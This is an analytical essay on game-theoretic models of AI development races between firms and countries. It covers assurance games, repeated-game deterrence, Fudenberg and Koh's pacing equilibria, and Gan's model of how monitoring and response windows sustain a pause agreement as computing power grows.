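The parties may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A thinks a lone advance carries a 40 percent risk and B thinks the risk is 20 percent. Under Gan's formulas, A wants to hold back if B does, but B wants to advance in either case. If A knows this, it will advance too, since a mutual race is worth 1.0 to it and holding back alone is worth 0.4. The less worried party can prevent an agreement by itself, so persuading the more worried one further achieves nothing.

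Two developers can agree that the technology is dangerous and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each trusts its own engineers and thinks the risk would be 20 percent if it advanced alone, but 40 percent if its rival did. Each then has T = 3.2 and S = 0.4, with C and R unchanged. Fear of the other's carelessness only makes holding back alone look worse. A developer that says it must build the technology before somebody less careful does is reasoning this way.

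Abraham and colleagues exclude such disagreements by assuming that both countries have the same information and perceptions, which they list as a limitation. They argue that cooperation requires the risks to be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other sees them too. If A and B both believe the 40 percent figure, but each suspects the other believes 20, they may race even though both would keep an agreement.

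AI company leaders' statements about the risk don't settle whether they are in an assurance game. The LessWrong post reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero. Ten percent is enough for an assurance game if doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, but Gan's example requires 34 percent. In his formulas, a catastrophe takes away at most everything a side could have had, which is 5 when winning control is worth 4.

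Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving toward restraint. They cite more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. This is good evidence that more people worry about AI, but weaker evidence that the game now favours restraint, because governments may have come to value winning more just as quickly. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.

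Rivals may also be unsure of each other's capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) studies how this uncertainty changes the choice between safety and speed. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes the same choice as a trade-off affected by what each side knows about its rivals.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams can be more dangerous when they know too much about each other's progress. A plausible reason is that a team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much safety it would have to give up to catch up. Roussel and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain, though they haven't modelled it. If they are right, inspectors should try to confirm that a rival has paused without revealing how far it had got.

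### What assumed payoffs can establish

Nobody has measured any of these payoffs, so a modeller can choose inputs that produce a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game, a game of chicken, or a game in which both states pause unprompted. Gan concedes that no evidence guides his values for survival and control.

The modellers reply that their models are meant to show which quantities matter and how. Abraham and colleagues offer theirs as a neutral way to separate risks that come from the technology from risks that come from incentives, which an agreement might change. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of their argument, Roussel and colleagues say they first want to establish that the conditions for a moratorium can hold, and that whether those conditions hold now is a separate question.

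One plausible counterexample like this is enough to refute the claim that states will always race out of self-interest. It does little to show that a pause would serve both sides today, because the same formulas give a different answer with a different value for survival or for the risk of a lone advance. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement would have to supply its own values and guess its rival's, and the rival has good reason to sound more worried than it is.

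## The threat to resume the race

The simplest way to study a threat to restart after a breach is to let the parties face the same choice over and over.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes a "grim" strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. Suppose A and B both follow this strategy and play once a year with the payoffs in Gan's original table, although Gan's governments choose only once. Each values next year's payoff at a fraction δ of this year's, because it is impatient or because the game may end before then. This δ is unrelated to the diffusion rate in the catch-up formula.

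A party that keeps the agreement gets C every year, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A party that breaks it gets T once and R in every later year, or T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With Gan's payoffs, the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. The numerator is the offender's gain in the year of the breach, and the denominator is how much its payoff then falls once the other side stops holding back. At δ = 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 25 and breaking it is worth 12.2, but at δ = 0.2, breaking it is worth slightly more.

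The threat is stronger when a mutual race is worse for the developers. If R, the payoff from a mutual race, were 2.0 instead of 1.0, δ would have to be at least 0.58 for the agreement to hold.

The threat also works only if neither side knows which year will be the last. If they knew, both would advance in that year, because neither could respond to a breach afterward. Neither would then have anything to lose by advancing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first. A pause with a fixed end date has this problem if nothing the parties value comes after it.

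### How an AI race differs from a repeated game

In a repeated game, each year starts afresh, but a developer that cheats for a year still has the better model after its rival resumes racing. If that lead raised the cheater's payoff in the later race from 1.0 to 1.6, for example, the threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.44.

The payoffs in the table also stay the same from year to year, but real profits and dangers change as AI developers become more capable, so a threat that is strong enough to sustain an agreement now may be too weak in two years.

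The game may also end early. If a breach lets B win outright, A has no next round in which to punish B, so B can ignore the threat no matter how patient it is. A disaster would also end the game. The risk of disaster makes resuming the race a harsher punishment, but A would face that risk too.

Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which leads last, conditions change and a disaster ends everything.

### A race against a rising safety threshold

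In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has already built. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. The threshold represents progress in making AI safe, or how well institutions have prepared.

The danger depends only on the more capable firm. There is no risk while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that may jump at the threshold and then grow as that firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm past the threshold can't remove the danger just by stopping, because its existing model remains dangerous until safety catches up.

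Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and equal progress by both raises it at rate α − β. The firms discount future profits at rate *r*, and development itself costs nothing.

A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. What a firm does under the pacing strategy depends on its position:

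- If it is behind, it races until it catches up.
- If it is ahead, it chooses whatever pays best against a follower that is racing. It may wait for the follower at once, race for a while before waiting, or never wait.
- If the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are somewhat above it, they stop until safety arrives. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because the wait would be too long and dangerous to be worth it.

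Both strategies depend only on the two capabilities and the threshold, not on what either firm did in the past. Economists call an equilibrium in such strategies Markov perfect. If one firm jumps ahead, the other will still race after it, because a firm races when it is behind.

### Three levels of danger

To compare races with different risks, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is with the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Their first theorem uses it to determine which strategies form an equilibrium:

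| Effective hazard | Both always race | Both follow the pacing strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Lasting restraint is impossible |
| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a mutual race with mutual pacing. When both firms race, each gains an extra 1 − *g* of capability per unit of time, and each unit raises profit at rate α − β. If the effective hazard is below the product of these, (α − β)(1 − *g*), the extra growth is worth the risk. A firm that races gets at least the value of a mutual race, whatever its rival does, so neither firm would keep pacing.

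The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If this firm slows down, it gives up growth at the full rate α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. So it tolerates more danger before slowing down.

The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)β. If one firm's progress did not reduce the other's profit, β would be zero and there would be no gap. The more each firm's progress reduces the other's profit, the wider the range of danger levels at which the firms can be stuck in a race even though both would prefer pacing.

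More dangerous technology and more patient firms both favour pacing. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing. It makes racing safer, but it also reduces the extra growth that racing offers, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is stronger. For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. With *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. Raising *g* to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

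Still, safety research can't always rule out a race. If the hazard grows slowly enough and in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capability can.

### One slowdown, two possible rivals

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9. Because this lies between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and the follower starts with 0.10.

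Suppose the leader slows to the speed of safety until the follower, racing at full speed, catches up. This takes 0.2 units of time, during which there is no risk.

If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race too. By slowing down, it has gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. Overall, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start.

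If the follower instead uses the pacing strategy, it still races until it catches up, but then both firms move along the threshold and the disaster never happens. Fudenberg and Koh do not report the leader's payoff in this case, but their formulas give 0.3699. The same slowdown lowers the leader's payoff by 1.5 percent against one rival and raises it by 7.3 percent against the other.

The two kinds of rival behave identically until the rival catches up with the leader, so the leader cannot tell during the slowdown which kind it faces. Suppose the leader could immediately see what the rival did next and resume racing if necessary. Slowing down would then be worthwhile if the leader thought the chance of a pacing rival was above about 17 percent.

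This figure is so low partly because the lead is small. If the lead were 0.3 instead of 0.1, slowing down at once would yield 0.3444 even against a rival sure to pace, less than the 0.3448 from racing. The leader would have to wait longer for its rival and give up a more valuable lead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a large lead makes it easier to pause, because the leader will probably win anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's race has no finish line, so the leader benefits only while it is ahead.

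In this model, a follower that slowed down as a sign of goodwill would make waiting less attractive to the leader, because the follower would take longer to catch up. A leader that intends to pause may also race a little first if it is already above the threshold. An observer who judged the firms' intentions by their current speeds could therefore misjudge both.

### Agreements that remember a breach

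A real agreement would probably distinguish between a party that is ahead because it cheated and one that is ahead for another reason. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study strategies that can depend on everything that has happened so far. They require these strategies to form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no party could gain by changing course, whatever has happened before, including a breach. This rules out threats that a party would not want to carry out.

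If the danger is low enough, even these strategies can't produce restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms starting level on the threshold will race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and

*r* + effective hazard > (α² + β²)/(α − β)

The second condition requires the firms to be impatient, so that a lead they might build later is worth little to them now. With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is 5. With *r* = 3 and an effective hazard below 0.5, the left-hand side is less than 3.5, so the condition fails and the theorem is inconclusive.

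A companion result limits the chance of disaster by any given date in any equilibrium. It applies if *r* is greater than α, safety improves at more than half of full development speed, and the firms start level on the threshold. A firm that pauses is then guaranteed a minimum payoff, because its rival would also lose everything in a disaster and so has a reason to be careful. Since both firms will have such a guarantee later, each can secure a little more now, and Fudenberg and Koh repeat this argument until the minimum stops rising. An outcome so dangerous that the firms' average payoff would fall below this minimum can't be an equilibrium.

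They also find that two firms that start level on the threshold can keep pacing forever if and only if, at every capability level they will pass through, each firm would rather they both pace than both race. This result holds for a broad class of profit functions, provided that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. The firms use the grim strategy, in which both race forever after any breach.

This condition does not depend on the temptation T, because the other side responds immediately and a cheat has no time to profit. In the yearly game, a cheat enjoyed T for a year before the other side responded. T also drops out of the repeated-game formula as the rounds get shorter, because δ approaches 1 and the condition becomes that C must be at least R.

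Under the profit formula above, developers do better pacing together than racing together whenever the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff. At those hazard levels, pacing is already an equilibrium even if no one remembers a breach. Threatening to race forever therefore does not make permanent pacing possible at any lower hazard.

### Would the wronged party really race?

Both the grim strategy and Gan's agreement rely on a party being willing to restart after a breach, which requires R to be greater than S. In terms of the inputs to his payoffs, Gan's condition is

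(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y

The left side is the share of control that a party wins back by restarting, multiplied by the chance of surviving a mutual race. The right side is the extra cost of development, plus the extra risk of catastrophe multiplied by the value of survival. In Gan's example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so the party gains 0.4 by restarting.

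That margin is fairly small. If nothing else changes, the threat fails when a party values survival at more than 3 instead of 1, or when a mutual race carries more than a 53 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 40. Either change gives the parties more reason to want an agreement but makes the threat that is supposed to sustain it less believable.

This problem arises when Gan replaces the risks in his example with those from his simulations, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breach by racing, so no amount of inspection can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. Until then, something else would have to keep the follower from cheating, such as sabotage or a ban on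 exports to it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, always racing stops being a best reply when the danger is high enough. But firms can still sustain pacing, because a firm that races alone faces the same hazard as in a mutual race. In Gan's example, advancing alone is only half as dangerous as a mutual race and wins the whole prize, so a firm that expects no response does very well by cheating.

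The two models differ on whether a second racer adds to the danger. If it does, as Gan assumes, retaliation endangers the party that retaliates. If only the most advanced system creates danger, a party that is behind can race to catch up without adding risk until it takes the lead, so its threat is easy to believe. A trailing party with careless security or poor safety practices would be closer to Gan's case.

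### The temptation to forgive

After a breach, even a party that would rather race than be left behind might prefer to forgive the breach and resume the pause. Each side expects 1.0 from a mutual race, but both could get 2.5 by agreeing to resume the pause. But if B expects to be forgiven, it has little reason not to cheat.

The punishments that usually support cooperation often leave everyone worse off than they would be if they continued some other way, so the parties have a reason to cancel them together. The economist Joseph Farrell raised this difficulty in 1983, according to a review of Van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin extended Van Damme's analysis to other games and asked when cooperation can last if punishments must not harm both players.

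A punishment can meet that requirement if the offender loses by it and the victim gains. Suppose that B has cheated, and that the agreement requires B to hold back for one year while A advances, after which both return to restraint. A gets 3.2 that year and B gets 0.6. Forgiving B at once would give A only 2.5, so A has no reason to do it. Over two years, B gets 3.2 + 0.6δ by cheating and 2.5 + 2.5δ by complying. Cheating therefore doesn't benefit B if δ is at least 0.37, which is only slightly more than the 0.32 required under the grim strategy.

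B must also be willing to accept its punishment. If refusing means a year of mutual racing and then facing the same penalty again, B does better by accepting it whenever δ is at least 0.21.

Later work supports the idea that cooperation can survive renegotiation. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost any two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that survives renegotiation in this sense, if the players are patient enough and the game never ends. *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs by making the conditions slightly stricter.

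These results are less reassuring for an AI race. A year in which only A advances could give A a lasting lead, and B may refuse a penalty it would never recover from. In Gan's example, a lone advance also doubles the risk of catastrophe compared with mutual restraint. Payments or some other penalty might be a safer way to compensate the victim. Gan does not analyse renegotiation. He also leaves repeated renewals of an agreement out of his game, although he notes that they could make cooperation easier.

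Fudenberg and Koh don't analyse renegotiation either, but their pacing strategy looks less vulnerable to it than a threat to race forever. If one firm jumps slightly ahead, the other races until it catches up, and then both go back to pacing. The offender loses its lead, and the firms have no permanent race to call off. But if the offender has gone too far past the threshold, both firms keep racing under this strategy.

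### Choosing between equilibria

At intermediate levels of danger, the same two firms could either race until disaster strikes or keep to a safe pace forever, and neither can bring about the better outcome by slowing down alone.

*Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that almost any behaviour over a limited stretch of an endlessly repeated game fits some equilibrium. So several years of racing do not prove that restraint is impossible, and several years of restraint would not prove that an agreement was secure.

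The parties' expectations of each other can decide the outcome. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that cannot resume once they stop, so neither can threaten to do so. The hazard comes only from building more advanced systems, and it ends when both firms stop. If each firm can see the other stop, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where it would want to stop if its rival were not advancing. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too.

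In the next version of the model, each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and it learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. Suppose each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did too. If trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

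The paper opens with remarks that suggest some AI leaders see themselves in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Aumann's argument about promises implies that such remarks are weak evidence of what either would do.

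When racing and pacing are both equilibria, an agreement can help without changing anyone's payoffs, because it gives each firm a reason to expect the other to pace. For instance, it could set a start date and a speed that both firms must keep to once they are level. Without an agreement, a firm that slowed down would be relying on its rival to guess its intentions.

Firms might also settle on a self-enforcing agreement that is worse for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh find that sufficiently patient firms can each earn more than they would by pacing if they take turns, with one racing past the threshold while the other waits. Each firm accepts its rival's turn because its own is coming, and both threaten to race forever if either breaks the pattern. Taking turns runs a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. With α = 2, this arrangement is possible only if *r* and the hazard add up to less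 than 2, so it can't happen in their main example, where *r* is 3.

### Limits of the model

Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate α, β, *g* or the hazard from data, so their theorem can't show which of the three cases applies to today's companies. The companies may also disagree about which case applies. In the model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast the danger grows beyond it. In practice, a developer could believe it was still below the threshold while its rival was sure the developer had crossed it, and each would accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

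The firms in the model also care only about their own profits, and safety improves at the same rate whatever they do. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to the harm a disaster does to everyone else. It might also be easier if the firms could speed up safety research.

More seriously, the model leaves out the possibility of winning the race. Profits grow smoothly with capability, and a firm that has fallen behind can always keep racing. If a short lead were enough to shut a rival out for good, as in Gan's example, the threat to resume would be useless once one firm had that lead. The model also includes only two firms, so it does not cover what happens when a third is free to ignore their agreement.

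Fudenberg and Koh assume in their main results that each firm sees the other's progress as it happens. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models until they release them.

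## Detecting a secret advance in time

A threat to resume the race deters a rival only if the rival expects others to discover its breach while they can still catch up. If they discover it after the rival has gained a decisive lead, resuming the race won't restore an even contest, and the rival keeps the benefit of cheating.

Arms-control officials have long recognised this problem. In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. According to Gan, an American government paper on verifying the treaty separated three tasks: collecting information about the other side, judging whether a violation mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Better inspectors help mainly with the first task.

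Gan calculates what he calls the response window, the time the other parties have to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. When the laggard cheats, the window in his model is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. In his main example, catching up takes 12 months and the leader can restart at once, so the window at the start of a pause is the full 12 months.

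### An agreement with paid inspectors

Gan's game covers one round of decisions between two countries, on a date when they review their pause:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they race and each gets R.
2. If it accepts, each country pays η*m* in advance, where η is the price of one unit of monitoring.
3. Each country then chooses whether to pause or to advance secretly, without seeing the other's choice.
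4. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* per month.
5. If the discovery comes within the response window, *w*, the honest country can restart, and both get R. If it comes too late, or if the honest country keeps waiting, the cheat gets T and the honest country gets S.

At *m* = 0.05, for example, a secret program would run for an average of 20 months before anyone found it. Gan simplifies the game by assuming that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a country can't call off a secret program once it starts.

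An agreement can work only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and its burden is small enough that both countries still want the agreement.

The chance that inspectors miss a secret program for the whole window is e^(−*mw*). A cheat therefore gets T with that probability and R otherwise. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

C ≥ e^(−*mw*) T + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) R

The cost of monitoring doesn't appear because both countries have already paid it. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters:

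*m* ≥ ξ / *w*, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

Gan's breakout temptation, ξ, is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, with the payoffs from his original table (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0). Halving the window doubles the monitoring the countries need.

The other condition comes from the decision to join. A country that joins and complies gets C − η*m*, and one that refuses gets R, so neither will accept more monitoring than

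*m* ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27 for both countries, so the limit is 1.5/27, or 0.056 discoveries per month. Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/*w* is at most 0.056, which means the window *w* must be at least 6.89 months. He calls this minimum the critical window.

With a 12-month window, the countries need only 0.032 discoveries per month. At that rate, finding a secret program would take 31 months on average, and the chance of finding it within the window is about 32 percent.

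Such a low chance of detection is enough because a country that cheats has more to lose than to gain. It gets 0.7 more than it would by complying if it succeeds, and 1.5 less if inspectors catch it in time. With a 32 percent chance of detection, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as complying. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still well above the 1.0 it would get from racing.

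### Why an agreement ages

While both countries comply, neither improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A laggard that starts cheating a year into the pause is as far behind as it was on the first day, but its own research is twice as productive. It copies from the leader no faster, so the time it needs to catch up falls by less than half, from 12 months to 8.6.

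As the window shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter a breach:

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries per month needed | What each country gets, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each country. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that no voluntary agreement can hold in this example. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breach, but both countries would rather race than pay them. Comparing the two countries' best models would show no change in the danger.

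An inspection system can also become too slow even if it still finds breaches as quickly as before. A system that takes ten months to find a breach is fast enough on the first day. A year later, the laggard would overtake the leader before the system found the breach.

The date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and the speed of the response:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
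|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. The agreement still holds at month 31.8 because the remainder of the planned 36-month pause is shorter than the time a cheat would need to catch up. The leader will restart on schedule before the cheat can overtake it. Gan's game doesn't cover this situation.

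Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's main example, the laggard's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement requires the laggard to match the leader, the chance of a catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by about a third in his simulations. This raises the payoff C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would have to check the safety research too, but the agreement still lasts longer if this adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

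The model does not separately represent the START paper's second task, judging whether a violation matters, because it assumes that every discovery is true and public. Real governments would argue about ambiguous evidence. A month of argument would use up as much of the window as a month's delay in restarting, and would move the last date from 18.9 to 14.8.

These dates matter because longer pauses reduce the risk more. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent with a mutual pause of 12 months, 7 percent with 24 months, and 2.3 percent with 36 months. This assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's treaty scenario, the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. With Gan's main inputs, the agreement would fail well before 2040.

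He suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. He takes the growth of computing power as given, so he doesn't consider limiting new chips. Such a limit would address the cause directly, since the window shrinks only because research capacity grows.

### Closely matched rivals

Less time is available when the laggard does more of its own research. The last date falls quickly as copying accounts for less of the laggard's initial progress:

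| Share of the laggard's progress that comes from the leader | Window at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0% | 6.0 | Never |

How much China copies from the United States is disputed, and the answer could therefore determine whether an agreement lasts a year and a half or never starts. If the laggard has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much.

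When the rivals are equally capable, a cheat moves ahead on the first day, so catching up can't be what makes a breach decisive. Gan asks instead how long a lead the cheat would need. If it needs 12 months' worth of progress at the speed of an open race, the window *d* months into the pause is

*w* = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12))

This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two. The agreement can hold until month 12.4, or not at all if six months' worth of progress is already decisive. Two leading companies in the same country are probably closer to this case than to the main example.

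Unequal stakes can make the last date earlier or later. If the leader expects to end up with 55 percent of the control in a race instead of 50, the laggard gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. The last date then falls to month 10.8, and at 60 percent it falls to month 2.9. If the leader expects only 45 percent, the laggard gains more by cooperating, and the agreement can hold until month 25.7.

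### Deterring a breach without preventing it

When monitoring is only just good enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats at the start of the pause has a 68 percent chance of succeeding. The agreement holds because cheating isn't worth the risk for a country with these payoffs. A government that values control more highly, or overestimates its ability to hide, may cheat and will probably succeed.

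The honest country might want better protection, but by Gan's formula, cutting the cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 discoveries per month, more than three times the rate either country will pay for. With these numbers, the countries can afford enough detection to make cheating unattractive, but not enough to make it unlikely to work.

These numbers are all illustrative, including the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, both of which Gan chose. The dates also depend on the assumption that a developer that cheats wins its prize by overtaking the paused leader, even if the leader later finishes first.

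If he uses the risks from his simulations instead of those in the table, the threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months, and monitoring becomes too expensive after 10.4. An agreement could then hold only for the four months or so between those points. If he lowers the chance of catastrophe in the leader's own full-speed program from 75 to 25 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep paying until month 5.3. The agreement therefore needs the danger to be high enough to justify paying for monitoring, but low enough that a country would still be willing to restart.

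Gan also leaves out discounting and the chance of a disaster before the round ends. Both would reduce the cheater's loss from being discovered late, so deterrence would take more monitoring. Month 18.9 is therefore the latest that discovery could still deter cheating, given his inputs. He also leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race when nobody had cheated.

The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates. Gan proves that catch-up time falls throughout a pause if the laggard's research capacity keeps growing, and catch-up time falls in every variation he tries.

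### Models that stay inside the company

Companies learn a good deal about each other from the models they release to the public, but they learn it late. In their model of pacing, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between building an AI model and releasing it. Until its release, the AI model is invisible to the rival and adds neither profit nor danger.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival doesn't notice for *L* units of time and keeps moving at the speed of safety, *g*. When the rival starts racing, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it never loses. Even prompt discovery therefore leaves the cheat with some lead, whereas in Gan's game a discovery in time takes away everything the cheat hoped to gain.

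Whether the lag matters depends on the effective hazard, their summary measure of how dangerous a race is. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases, using the same two cutoffs as before:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)**, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag is.
- **From there up to (1 − *g*)α**, they can sustain pacing if the lag is no longer than some maximum, *L**. The proof also requires that the hazard always stay below (1 − *g*)α.
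- **At or above (1 − *g*)α**, they can sustain pacing at any lag. Racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even for a firm whose rival will never respond.

The maximum lag rises steeply with the hazard. With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and a hazard that is the same everywhere above the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 1.0, there is no maximum. A mutual race remains an equilibrium at every lag, so better information makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

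In the middle case, a firm can gain by letting others see its unreleased models. A rival that knows it would notice any acceleration at once has less reason to fear pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer's internal systems. Their example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. The evaluator would have to report on capabilities soon after they appear, because a report that arrived only when the model was released would not shorten the detection lag.

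Assuming that a hidden model changes nothing until its release probably understates the problem. Developers use their own models to speed up research, so a secret lead could grow faster than assumed here. An unreleased model could also cause a disaster inside the company that built it.

### How faster detection can backfire

More information doesn't always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, firms that stop can't restart. Each firm watches for reassuring news that its rival has stopped, rather than for evidence of cheating, and that news arrives after a random delay.

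If a firm takes long enough to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium even when both firms would rather stop. The firm that stopped first would fall behind until its rival found out, and the rival would keep adding to the danger in the meantime. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, both firms eventually stop. Each would still like the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat too far, but they overshoot less as the delay shrinks.

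This changes when a firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The same example then gives three results:

| Average delay before a stop is visible | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| Longer than about 2.3 units of time | Stop together at an agreed moment, although racing forever is also an equilibrium |
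| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 | Only race until disaster |
| Shorter than about 0.6 | Gain by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow |

If a firm learns only slowly whether its rival has stopped, waiting for proof adds a lot of danger, because the danger keeps growing in the meantime. When the news comes somewhat faster, waiting adds less danger, so each firm is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Neither then stops, so no proof arrives. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the news comes much faster.

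This result doesn't apply directly to Gan's pause, because parties that can restart have another way to protect themselves. But the same difficulty could arise on the first day of a pause, since each side may want inspectors to confirm that the other has halted before it halts too. A modest improvement in inspection could then make it harder to coordinate the start of an agreement.

### What inspectors could check

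Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited facilities. Research would also be open to view.

Counting chips shows how much computing a country could do, but during Gan's pause both countries may keep adding chips and using them to serve customers and study safety. A secret program could run on those chips, so inspectors also need to know how the chips are being used. The audits are meant to show this, but they cover only the data centres that inspectors know about.

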